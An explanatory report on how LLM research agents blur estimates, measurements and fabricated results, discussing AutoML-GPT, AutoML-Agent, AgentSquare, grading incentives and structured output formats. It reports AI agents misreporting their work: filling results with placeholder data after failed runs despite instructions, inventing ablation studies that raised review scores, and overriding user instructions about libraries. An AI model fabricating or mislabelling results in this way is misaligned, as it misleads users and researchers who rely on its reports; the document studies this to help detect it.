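# Hallucinated results in LLM agents asked to estimate experimental outcomes without running experiments

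## What separates an estimate from a measurement and from a fabricated result?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write new text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a plan or a command, ordinary software executes the command, and the output goes back to the model as more text. This repeats until the task ends. Researchers now use agents for machine-learning research itself, and an agent may pick the question, write the code, start the experiments and draft the paper.

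An experiment in this field usually means training a model on some data and then scoring it on other data. Each execution of an experiment, called a run, can take minutes or occupy several processors for days, so some systems have the agent estimate the result instead. One such system is AutoML-Agent, which assembles machine-learning pipelines from a written request. The agent then supplies accuracies, parameter counts and training times that look the same as measured ones. To tell them apart, a reader needs the run log, the stored record of what the agent did and what its code printed, because an accuracy can't have come from a run whose log contains no training.

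Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination in language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for overconfident, plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. A fourth answer might have been correct by luck, but it would still have been unfounded. Guessed accuracies are correct far more often than guessed birthdays, so this report defines a hallucination as model output stated as fact without support in data, sources or computation, even if it happens to be correct.

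### One table, three kinds of number

Suppose a user asks an agent for a table comparing three well-known neural networks that classify images: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16. The table should give each network's accuracy on ImageNet-1K (a standard test with 1,000 categories), its number of parameters, and how long it would take to train on the user's own four graphics processors. Training would follow the user's own recipe, which includes settings such as the number of passes through the training data and how the software distorts the images. The user also tells the agent not to train anything.

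Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and their count follows from the architecture. The last layer of ResNet-50, for instance, connects 2,048 inputs to 1,000 categories, so it has 2,048,000 weights plus 1,000 offsets. All the layers together have 25.6 million parameters, the figure given in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation of a widely used software library. An agent can calculate this count from the architecture without training anything, though it may make an arithmetic mistake or use the wrong variant of the design.

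Accuracy is another matter. PyTorch offers two sets of trained parameters for ResNet-50. Both have 25.6 million parameters, and one scores 76.13% while the other scores 80.858%. The lower-scoring set comes from what PyTorch calls "a simple training recipe". Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, put the general point as a formula:

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

Here A is the architecture, T the training settings and N the measurement noise. They compared recipes for an unchanged ResNet-50 and found accuracies from 75.3% to 80.4%. Noise had a smaller effect. When they repeated one recipe with 100 different random seeds (a seed fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the images), the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports an average accuracy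 of 90.7% over many seeds and a best of 91.4%. In principle the code, the data and the seed very nearly determine the outcome, but finding out what it is requires running the training.

Training time can be only partly calculated. Wightman and colleagues report 110 hours on four V100 processors for a recipe with 600 passes through the data and 55 hours for one with 300, so the time is proportional to the number of passes. Their 100-pass recipe also used smaller training images, with about half as many pixels. Scaling the 55 hours by passes and pixels gives a little over nine hours, but the reported figure is 15. Reading and distorting the images may account for some of the gap, and so may the cards used for that recipe, which had less memory. An agent that knows only the amount of arithmetic will miss these effects, because they depend on how a particular machine behaves.

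| Classifier | Accuracy with the user's recipe | Parameters | Training time on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Unmeasured. PyTorch lists 76.13% and 80.858% for two other recipes | 25.6 million | Unmeasured. Wightman and colleagues report 15 to 110 hours for their recipes |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Unmeasured. PyTorch lists 77.692% | 5.3 million | Unmeasured |
| ViT-B/16 | Unmeasured. PyTorch lists 81.072% | 86.6 million | Unmeasured |

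The published accuracies are real measurements that other people made under other recipes. The agent may quote them, with their source, as a guide to the empty cells, but it must not enter them there as results for the user's recipe.

### Where a number comes from

A measurement here is a number that a run produced and that a reader can trace to the run's output. Metrologists use the word more widely. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, covers any process of experimentally obtaining values for a quantity, including counting, and a 2013 annotation extends "experimentally" to models and calculations. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps the definition. On that reading, a calculated training time could be called a measurement. But the entry also presupposes a specified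 procedure and a calibrated measuring system, and a language model that writes "78%" from memory has neither. If the agent builds the untrained ResNet-50 in code and has the code count the parameters, the printed count is a measurement even in the narrow sense.

An estimate is a number given for an outcome that nobody has measured, and labelled as such. The label is part of the definition.

Provenance is the record of where a number came from. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), the introduction to a web standard for such records, describes it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its reliability. For a cell in the classifier table, that means the run, the output file and the code behind the figure. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), who traced numbers in agent-written papers back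 to the agents' files, reduce provenance to the question "which run produced it?" Often the number came from a real run, but the wrong one. If the agent trains ResNet-50 under two recipes and reports the accuracy of one for the other, the number is misattributed rather than invented, and the error needs a different remedy. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also warn that a number missing from the files was not necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed it and never saved it.

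Whether a number was measured and whether it is correct are separate questions. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent did measure the balance by running code, and its values were within a few per cent of the reference, but the figure was still wrong because the agent had silently left out a weighting for the share of land in each grid cell.

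A fabricated result is a number presented as a measurement although no run produced it. This definition leaves out intent because the agent's state of mind makes no difference to someone reading its results. The rule that the US Office of Research Integrity (2025) applies to health research supported by the Public Health Service also defines fabrication without requiring a motive, as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct, however, requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, where recklessness means indifference to a known risk. A researcher who knows that agents invent numbers and publishes an agent's table unchecked might meet the recklessness standard, but there is no settled way to apply that standard to the agent.

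### Four ways to fill one cell

Take the cell for ResNet-50's accuracy, and suppose that somebody later trains the network with the user's recipe and gets 78.1%. (The figures in these four cases are made up for illustration.)

| Case | What the report has in the cell | What the run log contains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled and right | "about 78%, estimated, not run" | No training | Estimate |
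| Labelled and wrong | "about 74%, estimated, not run" | No training | Estimate, in error |
| Lost label | "78%" | No training; an earlier draft had "estimated" | Fabricated result |
| Failed run | "78.4%" | A training script that crashed | Fabricated result |

The figure that lost its label is a worse entry than the wrong estimate, even though it is much closer to the truth. A reader who sees "about 74%, estimated, not run" knows that the experiment still has to be run and can decide whether the choice of classifier justifies running it. If the entry is only "78%", the reader has no reason to ask whether the experiment was run. Someone else may then use the figure as a baseline, with no way to check that it is nearly right, which it is only by accident.

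Wrong estimates are judged by calibration, which is how closely an agent's estimates, or the confidence it states with them, agree with the results of real runs. Suppose an agent gives a hundred ranges and labels each "80% likely". If it is well calibrated, about eighty of the ranges will contain the later result. A single labelled estimate that misses by four points is therefore weak evidence about the agent, and may come from a good estimator.

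An estimate can lose its label without anyone inventing a result. The agent writes "estimated" in a footnote, then a second agent (or a person in a hurry) copies the table into the paper without the footnote. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the same weakness in climate data. A free-running climate simulation and a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by blending a model with observations, both load as ordinary arrays of numbers, and the files don't record that they are different kinds of data. One agent pipeline subtracted a reanalysis baseline from a simulation of the future and treated the difference as climate change, although part of it came from the simulation's bias. Each file was correct, and only a review caught the mistake. Their remedy is to attach the label to the data in a form that software can check. The classifier table needs the same kind of label, probably in the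 cell itself.

In the failed-run case, the user allows training, but the script crashes and the agent fills the cell with a plausible value. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *MLR-Bench* when they gave research tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 8 of 10 tasks, the agent based its results on synthetic or placeholder data, often after a runtime error or a missing software dependency, and the behaviour persisted when the instructions forbade fabrication. The researchers suspect the agent had learned to prioritise output that looks complete over output that is correct. Agents can also fabricate results without a crash. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an automated reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, and the writing agent often made them up, after which the review score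 rose.

Newer systems can do better, at least with built-in supervision. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which subordinate agents hallucinated or misrepresented results five times. A coordinating agent instructed to double-check their work caught all five before the final draft. Two case studies are a small sample, but they suggest the failed-run case depends a good deal on how the system is set up.

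### Is a requested estimate a hallucination?

One objection is that calling the result a hallucination blames the agent for following instructions. The user asked for the table and ruled out training, so the user knew that every accuracy in it had to be a guess.

The objection is correct for labelled estimates, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. Under its definition, a model hallucinates when its output contains a claim that is false against a stated reference, such as a source document, a database or the state of a computer. The paper treats "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and says an evaluator should mark a claim as unknown when nothing can settle it. If the reference is a run log that contains no training, "ResNet-50 will probably reach about 78%" does not conflict with it, but "ResNet-50 reached 78%"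 does, because it implies a run that never took place. The second claim stays false even if a run next week gives exactly 78%.

An unlabelled estimate is misleading even if the user remembers telling the agent not to train. When the table is shared with a colleague or copied into a paper, its new readers haven't seen that instruction and can't tell from the cell alone that the number is an estimate.

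A request for an estimate also doesn't justify more precision than the evidence supports. An agent that writes "78.43%, estimated" has labeled the number correctly but still claimed too much precision. Kalai and colleagues describe the same habit in exam candidates, who bluff with "September 30" when they could only defend "sometime in autumn". ImageNet accuracy varies by about 0.1 points between seeds, so even a single real run can't support two decimals as a description of a recipe. An agent that has run nothing also faces a range of some five points between recipes. Knowing the user's recipe should narrow that range, though by how much is an empirical question. The same number of digits would be fine for the parameter count, because they come from a calculation.

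Ranges sometimes make the table useless for choosing a classifier. PyTorch lists 77.692% for EfficientNet-B0, which is between its two figures for ResNet-50, so which classifier scores higher depends on the training recipe. Overlapping ranges would show the user that choosing between the two requires running the experiment.

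## Why are agents told to estimate, and how do such systems work?

An agent can propose a new design for a neural network in seconds, but training the network may take days. Training 50 variants of the 110-hour ResNet-50 recipe one after another on the same four processors would take about 5,500 hours, or seven and a half months.

Testing can be expensive even when there is nothing to train. Shang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSquare*, searched for good designs of language-model agents. They say that evaluating one simple agent on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, costs around $60. Their building blocks can be combined in 1,050 ways, so testing every combination at that price would cost about $63,000 for a single benchmark. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) describes the cost of repeatedly writing, running and revising code as a bottleneck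 for machine-learning agents generally.

One way to save computing time is to shorten the training runs. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a planning agent proposes a batch of network designs, at most one per graphics processor. Each design gets only a set percentage of its planned training, with a time limit in minutes, and the finalists then get the full training, up to 24 hours. The early scores are still measurements, but they are taken on barely trained networks. A system that estimates skips even this short training and asks the language model for the result instead.

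### AutoML-GPT and the predicted training log

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is older than language-model agents. The software usually tries combinations of models and hyperparameters, scores each one on real data and keeps the best. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

*AutoML-GPT* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gave much of this work to GPT-4. The system starts with a short data card, which gives the dataset's name, input type, possible labels and usual metric, and a short model card, which gives the model's name, structure and settings. It combines the cards with the user's requests into one paragraph of instructions, which GPT-4 uses to work out how to prepare the data, which model to use and which hyperparameters to start with.

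GPT-4 then writes a predicted training log, as text, for the proposed settings. A real log records how a network scores on its training data and on held-out data after each pass, and engineers read it to decide what to change. The system adjusts the hyperparameters based on the predicted log, in the paper's words "without training on real machines". The user can also ask for changes at this point. In a question-answering example, a user asks for a faster system, and the reply offers more speed "without sacrificing too much performance". The system bases its further tuning on the predicted logs too.

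For a dataset new to the system, Zhang and colleagues added information from real runs. They fine-tuned an image classifier on several small datasets of fifteen classes each to find the best hyperparameters, and recorded the results. Then they made up a new dataset with ten other classes. Using a text encoder, which turns descriptions into lists of numbers that software can compare, they found the new labels 60% similar to one earlier dataset and 40% similar to another. GPT-4 recommended settings on that basis.

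Zhang and colleagues report 98% accuracy with the recommended settings, against an average of 80% with randomly chosen ones. When GPT-4 suggested settings without seeing the earlier datasets, accuracy was 82%. The model's unaided knowledge therefore added about two points, and the measured results from similar datasets added another sixteen. These figures come from one small dataset, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from the real runs.

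The 98% may not be a measurement. The paper doesn't state that anyone trained a network on the new dataset with the recommended settings, and its diagram of the experiment includes a predicted log for that dataset, although the comparison with random settings reads like a comparison of trained networks. Elsewhere, the paper explains that the log is a prediction, then immediately says the system can "automatically conduct the training and return the training log". A reader who saw only the quoted sentence would take the log for a real one.

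In another, clearer test, Zhang and colleagues actually trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, with GPT-4's suggested settings on a census dataset called UCI Adult. It reached 85.92%. This confirms that the settings work, but without a score for other settings, it doesn't show that the predicted log helped to find them. The paper also gives no figure for how closely predicted logs match real ones, which is the main thing a reader would want to know about a system that tunes on them.

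### AutoML-Agent codes and runs one plan

*AutoML-Agent* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) divides the work among several agents and ends with a real run. The user receives a ready-to-use trained model. The system is meant for people without a background in AI, who are unlikely to question its choice of model.

Suppose a user wants to classify photographs of butterflies, one of the tasks the researchers tested. The Agent Manager first checks that the request is valid and asks for clarification if it isn't. A Prompt Agent converts the request into a structured format that software can read. The Agent Manager then looks up relevant knowledge from outside sources and draws up several plans. One plan might adapt a large pretrained network to the butterflies, and another might train a small network with heavier distortion of the images.

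The manager splits each plan into smaller tasks, such as loading the data, choosing a model and tuning its hyperparameters, and hands them to a Data Agent and a Model Agent. Trirat and colleagues write in the paper's slides that these two agents "simulate execution through prompting". Each agent receives a task as text and replies with text about how it would turn out, instead of running code and reading the output as an ordinary system would.

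The Data Agent retrieves, prepares and analyses the dataset. The Model Agent searches for suitable models and tunes, profiles and ranks them. Profiling a model means describing its properties, typically its size, speed and expected performance. If nobody has trained a given network on the butterfly photographs, any accuracy in its profile must be a guess or a figure from another dataset, and a ranking based on it is no more reliable.

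The Agent Manager picks the best plan based on the simulation. An Operation Agent writes, runs and debugs the code only after that choice. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* lists AutoML-Agent among the systems that save computation by pruning steps with the model's "internal priors", meaning what the model expects from its training.

Trirat and colleagues also added checks at several stages, which they call multi-stage verification. The checks steer the agents back to the user's requirements and help the Operation Agent produce working code. A check on a simulated plan can catch problems such as a model that is too large for the user's phone or a step that doesn't fit the data, but it can't catch a wrong accuracy estimate in the same way, because no accuracy has been measured at that stage.

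The researchers tested the system on fourteen datasets covering seven kinds of task, from image classification to time-series forecasting. They report that it completed the whole process more often than existing systems, and that its models outperformed models built by people. These results are for pipelines that the Operation Agent had coded and run. Trirat and colleagues also acknowledge that language models can hallucinate or write faulty code, which they say leads to extra rounds of revising and retrying. But an error about a plan that the manager drops causes no retries, because the system never runs that plan.

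### The speed gain over tree search

The main evidence that simulation saves time is a comparison with *SELA* (2024), a system that runs every candidate it considers. SELA represents the possible designs for a machine-learning pipeline as a tree of choices. In each trial, an agent turns one set of choices into a detailed plan, writes the code and runs it to get a score. The scores determine which branch the search tries next. A later variant, *I-MCTS* (2025), starts with the language model's estimates and shifts towards real scores as they come in.

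Trirat and colleagues report that AutoML-Agent was about eight times faster than SELA, with similar or better results. Simple arithmetic shows where a gain of this kind comes from. Suppose there are K candidates, that coding one takes time c, that training it takes time r, and that simulating it takes time s. Then

time to run every candidate = K(c + r)

time to simulate all and run one = Ks + c + r

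Take 20 candidates, three minutes to code each and one minute to simulate each (the figures are made up).

| Training time per candidate | Run all 20 | Simulate 20, run one | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 100 minutes | 25 minutes | 4 times |
| 1 hour | 21 hours | 1 hour 23 minutes | 15 times |
| 10 hours | 201 hours | 10 hours 23 minutes | 19 times |

The speed-up grows with the training time and approaches the number of candidates. The comparison with SELA is near the short end of the range of training times. The project page for *AutoML-Agent* lists six tabular datasets for this comparison, with between 700 and about 86,000 training rows, and conventional models usually train on tables of that size in seconds or minutes. The speed-up could therefore be well above eightfold on large neural networks, but the researchers would need to test that, and these six datasets don't show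 whether the simulated ranking would be as accurate there.

The comparison also doesn't isolate what simulation contributed, because the two systems differ in other ways. AutoML-Agent looks up outside knowledge and splits its plans into parts for specialised agents. The ablation study, in which Trirat and colleagues removed parts of the system, doesn't isolate the effect of simulation either. They found that splitting the plans and verifying the work both helped, compared with planning from retrieved knowledge alone. To learn whether the simulation picks the right plan, they would have to run the rejected plans as well and see how often one of them did better than the chosen plan. This would have been feasible with datasets this small.

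### AgentSquare's predictor has real scores to go on

Shang and colleagues use estimates more sparingly. In AgentSquare, every candidate agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. The researchers took the modules from 16 published agents and gave them a common interface, so that one agent's planning module works with another's memory module. The search starts with a pool of well-designed agents whose scores have been measured.

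It then alternates between two operations:

- In module evolution, a language model writes new modules as code. The system puts each new module into the current agent, tests the resulting agents for real and adds their scores to the pool.
- In module recombination, a language model proposes new combinations of existing modules. A second language model, the performance predictor, estimates how each would score, and the combination with the highest estimate goes on to the next round.

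The predictor is a surrogate, used in place of a run because it takes fewer resources. It is "in-context" because it estimates a new agent's score from the measured scores of earlier agents in its prompt, without being trained for the task. If three different agents with a certain memory module have scored badly, the predictor can lower its estimate for a fourth agent that uses it. AutoML-Agent's simulation uses retrieved knowledge and the model's own predictions, without a growing set of scores from the user's task.

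AgentSquare also relies on its estimates for a shorter time. The combination with the highest predicted score becomes the starting point for the next round of evolution, where the system tests modified versions of it. If the predictor badly overrated the combination, those versions will probably score poorly, and the system will record their scores in the pool. An estimate that is too low is not corrected, because the system drops the combination without testing it.

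The agents that AgentSquare found scored on average 17.2% better than the best human designs across six benchmarks. The predictor can explain only part of that gain, because a random search over the modules also beat all twelve hand-made agents on four of the six benchmarks. On ALFWorld, for example, random search scored 0.620 and the best hand-made agent scored 0.567. Much of the gain seems to come simply from being able to mix modules.

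### The plans that nobody runs

AutoML-Agent and AgentSquare use estimates only to decide what to try, which is a clear defence against the charge that they rely on invented numbers. In AutoML-Agent, the model that the user receives has actually been trained, and its score is measured. If the simulated accuracy was 90% and the real accuracy is 80%, the run reveals the error.

This is a good answer as far as the delivered model is concerned. It doesn't cover the candidates that the estimates eliminated. Take the three image classifiers from the earlier table, and suppose the user now allows one training run. The agent estimates all three accuracies, trains the classifier with the highest estimate and delivers it. (The figures are again made up, apart from the 78.1% carried over from the earlier example, which was made up too.)

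| Classifier | Agent's estimate | Accuracy if trained with the user's recipe | Does the agent train it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 78.1% | Yes |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77% | 77.4% | No |
| ViT-B/16 | 76% | 80.6% | No |

The agent trains ResNet-50 and gets 78.1%, within a point of its estimate. ViT-B/16 would have scored 80.6%, so the user has lost 2.5 points, but the run log doesn't show this. Perhaps the agent marked ViT-B/16 down because such networks have a reputation for needing very large datasets, and overlooked a part of the user's recipe that makes up for this. Training the top two candidates wouldn't have helped either, because the agent had ranked ViT-B/16 last.

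The example also shows why such errors are hard to learn from. If the agent had overestimated ResNet-50 at 84%, it would have run the model and found the mistake. But it underestimated ViT-B/16 by 4.6 points, and because it runs only the winners, it will never find that error. Anyone who later compares the agent's estimates with its runs will see only a single miss of 0.9 points.

How often this happens depends on how large the errors are compared with the gaps between candidates. An error that all the candidates share is harmless: if every estimate is three points too high, the order stays the same. Suppose instead that each estimate has its own random error, independent of the others and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the better of two candidates is really ahead by d. The chance that the estimates put the two in the wrong order is

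P(wrong order) = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is two points, a candidate with a real lead of 2.5 points loses about 19% of the time, and one with a lead of one point about 36% of the time. Adding more candidates makes things worse for the best one, since any of its rivals may get a lucky overestimate.

In AutoML-Agent's defence, every search leaves most candidates untested. SELA runs only as many trials as its budget allows, and human researchers drop most ideas on a hunch. The estimates are useful if they lead to better choices than another use of the same time would. The comparison with SELA counts in AutoML-Agent's favour, because SELA scores its candidates by running them and should have performed clearly better if AutoML-Agent's simulation had regularly discarded much better plans, but it did not. This evidence is indirect and comes from six tabular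 datasets, and both systems may have missed the same good plans.

Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs a working butterfly classifier by tomorrow may gladly give up 2.5 points to avoid two more training runs, but someone who wants to know which classifier is best needs the ranking to be correct. In *ML-Agent* (2025), the agent must mark each new statement in its research plan as guessed or confirmed, and performance numbers count as confirmed only after it has run the code and seen the output. Under that rule, the 76% for ViT-B/16 would stay marked as a guess. Without the mark, the three estimates could go into a paper as evidence that ViT-B/16 is the weakest of the three classifiers, when it is the strongest.

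## Where do the numbers come from when nothing has been run?

In the last example, an agent estimated without a training run that ViT-B/16 would reach 76%. A language model can produce such a figure by recalling a published result, calculating it from known facts, or guessing from similar cases. Each method fails in a different way, and a reader who sees only "76%" can't tell which one the model used.

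### Recalling a published figure

Models recall facts best when many documents repeat them. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Rare facts are harder, especially when nothing else in the training text hints at them. For facts without such hints, like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often a model is wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a very large body of text. The share of these facts that the model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appears only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

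Accuracies are more predictable than birthdays, but repetition in the training data should matter for them too. The standard accuracy of ResNet-50 appears in many papers and tutorials, while the accuracy of an unusual variant may appear in a single table.

A model also can't recall papers published after its training data ends. *Priced Guidance* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 saw only the titles of 849 papers from a popular daily list and had to describe their methods and findings. Another model compared each answer with a summary of the real paper and scored it from 0 to 100. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for papers from December 2025, presumably because the training data contained few of the later ones. The lower score is still well above zero. A title reveals enough for a model to write a plausible summary, so a user who doesn't know the paper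 would have trouble noticing that the model wasn't recalling it.

A model that recognizes a paper may still get its numbers wrong. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 published studies and told it not to guess. It answered that it knew 14 of them, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 standard deviations of the published value. That margin was generous, since the researchers class effects smaller than 0.2 as negligible. The prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer, so the model may have given effect sizes for only some of the 14.

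A correctly recalled number may come from a different experiment than the one the agent was asked about. It may have been measured with a different training recipe, as with PyTorch's two accuracies for ResNet-50, or on different test images. Most classifiers, for example, score lower on ImageNet-V2, a later test set with the same 1,000 categories, than on the original ImageNet test set.

### Calculation and analogy

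A model can calculate an answer when the request contains everything that determines it, as with a parameter count, but it can still make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found the single D. An agent can avoid most such errors by using code to do the arithmetic.

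However, code can't supply a missing fact. Training time is roughly the number of training images times the number of passes, divided by the number of images the machine processes per second. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images, so 100 passes take about 14 hours at 2,500 images per second and 24 hours at 1,500. If the agent doesn't know the speed of the user's machine, it has to recall or guess one, and the careful division then makes the result look better supported than it is.

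A model has to estimate the accuracy of an untried recipe at least partly by analogy. It might start from a published figure for ResNet-50, add a point because the user's recipe trains for longer, and subtract something because the images are smaller. This works if the known cases are close to the new one and the model can estimate fairly well how much each difference matters.

Chemistry offers a cleaner test of analogy, because researchers can check whether a model has memorised a dataset. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) reports what happened when language models predicted properties of molecules without seeing any solved examples:

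| Dataset | Typical correlation with the measured values | Signs of recall | Size of the predicted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney (solubility in water) | 0.78 | No better than chance | – |
| Antiviral potency, published after the models' training | 0.37 | Almost none | Wrong, though the order was partly right |
| QM7 (energies of small molecules) | 0.01 | – | Often around 100, when the real values lie between −500 and −2,500 |

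The Delaney result shows that a model can predict well without having memorised the answers. The antiviral result matters more for an agent that fills in tables. The antiviral predictions ranked the molecules in roughly the right order, but their values were less accurate than using the average for every molecule. An agent with this kind of error could still choose a good classifier, but the accuracies it estimated would be useless as a baseline for someone else's experiment.

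### Why a model answers instead of declining

A model that can't recall or calculate a figure could simply decline to give one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being correct, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

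expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Answering is better whenever p is above zero. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

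p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints two for this case, but its formula gives three.) Suppose a test asks for the accuracy of ResNet-50 under some recipe and accepts anything within one point.

| Chance that the guess is close enough | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, three points off for an error | Score for "I don't know" |
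|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't reward a model for labeling an estimate as an estimate. If the grader checks only the number, "about 78%, estimated, not run" gets the same score as "78%", even though the label separates an estimate from a fabricated result.

The argument shows what these tests reward, but not why a particular model guessed on a particular occasion. Developers also train models on other signals, some of which favour honesty. Guessing begins even earlier, in pretraining, which alone produces errors on rare facts. But the argument explains why guessing could persist despite years of work on reducing it.

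### Forms with no room for "unknown"

Agents often have to answer in a fixed form with named fields so that other software can read the result. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how this requirement affects a model that would otherwise decline to answer. He showed thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. He kept the post and the question the same and varied the answer format.

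GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in ordinary prose. When a form required it to pick a sentiment, list themes and quote a typical reply, it invented them in all 40 trials. When every field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, it invented nothing. The model could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, and it invented answers mainly when the form gave it no way to report that.

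Letting models answer "insufficient evidence" doesn't help all of them. The nine smaller, freely downloadable models in the test still invented answers in 60 to 100% of trials. Usman also explicitly told six models not to infer sentiment, but four of them filled in the required form as before. Size doesn't explain the differences between models. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form every time, the larger Sonnet 4.6 invented answers in 90% of trials, and the still larger Opus 4.8 did so in 13%. Usman concludes that a model's resistance to inventing answers depends on how its developer trained it.

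A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 always chose a customer mood from the fixed list, but in the free-text field for a quotation it wrote that no quote was available. An accuracy field is like the fixed list because it accepts "78.4" but has no option for "not run". Usman didn't test numerical fields or experiments, so this is an extrapolation, but AutoML-Agent's request for simulated results seems likely to lead a model to invent values in the same way.

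Correct formatting is also poor evidence that the values are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time still got 17 to 31% of individual values wrong.

A plain-language prompt can lead a model to invent results, just as a form can. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes machine learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. An early version of its writing prompt required confidence intervals and ablation studies in every paper. When the system hadn't run any ablations, it occasionally made up a whole table of them. The developers solved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

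### Filling gaps with what is familiar

The same system also invented details that nobody had asked for. In one case study, it wrote an 11-page paper about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The developers found that the numbers in the main results table matched the experimental logs exactly. But the system wrote that the experiments had run on V100 processors, when they had run on much newer H100s. According to the developers, it had no way to determine which hardware it was using. It also guessed the version of PyTorch, which it could have looked up. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, repeats the hardware example.

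The model probably wrote "V100" because machine-learning papers usually name their hardware, and for years that was often the V100. The mistake can make readers misinterpret correct numbers nearby. A reader who sees a measured training time next to "V100" will expect training to be much faster on an H100, although the time was measured on an H100.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, found that familiar habits can even override instructions. They had agents attempt four machine-learning research projects from idea to finished paper, and three failed. Among the recurring problems was what they call "bias toward training data defaults":

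- The coding agent kept using an outdated command for a cloud computing service, although its instructions and the current documentation gave the new one.
- In a project on the card game Hanabi, it installed a software library that nobody maintains any more. After the researchers told it to use another, it blamed unrelated errors on the new library and switched back.
- It loaded a dataset of harmful requests as if it had the usual columns for prompts and responses, and at first ignored a separate column with the context of each request.

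The agent also made up hyperparameters instead of looking them up in the plan. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to long sessions, in which the agent lost track of earlier decisions. Their evidence is qualitative, comes from only four projects, and concerns commands and settings rather than results. Still, it suggests how estimates could go wrong. If an agent falls back on the usual settings even when given others, its estimate for the user's recipe may really be for the standard recipe, and nobody would notice without running the experiment.

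### Separating memory from evidence in TwinLab-Bench

An agent that gives the right answer may have worked it out from an experiment or remembered it from a paper. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) is designed to distinguish the two, using 52 tasks that are each based on the records of a real laboratory. The agent under test receives what the laboratory knew at some point in its work, designs further experiments within a budget, and reports its conclusions. A second agent plays the laboratory, looking up the recorded result of each requested experiment or, for settings close to the recorded ones, calculating a result with programs fitted to the laboratory's data.

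To check whether models were answering from memory, Wan and Zhu first asked them about the tasks without tools or data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the source of 9 tasks and worked out the answer to 2, but recalled no conclusions. Claude Fable 5.2 named 16 sources and recalled one conclusion. Recognising a source didn't help Opus 5.5 in the full test, where it averaged 43.3 points on tasks whose source it had named and 43.2 on the rest.

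With the budget for experiments set to zero, neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash, a cheaper model, passed any of 33 tasks that lacked the decisive data. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed 6, and at least one of the tested models passed 28.

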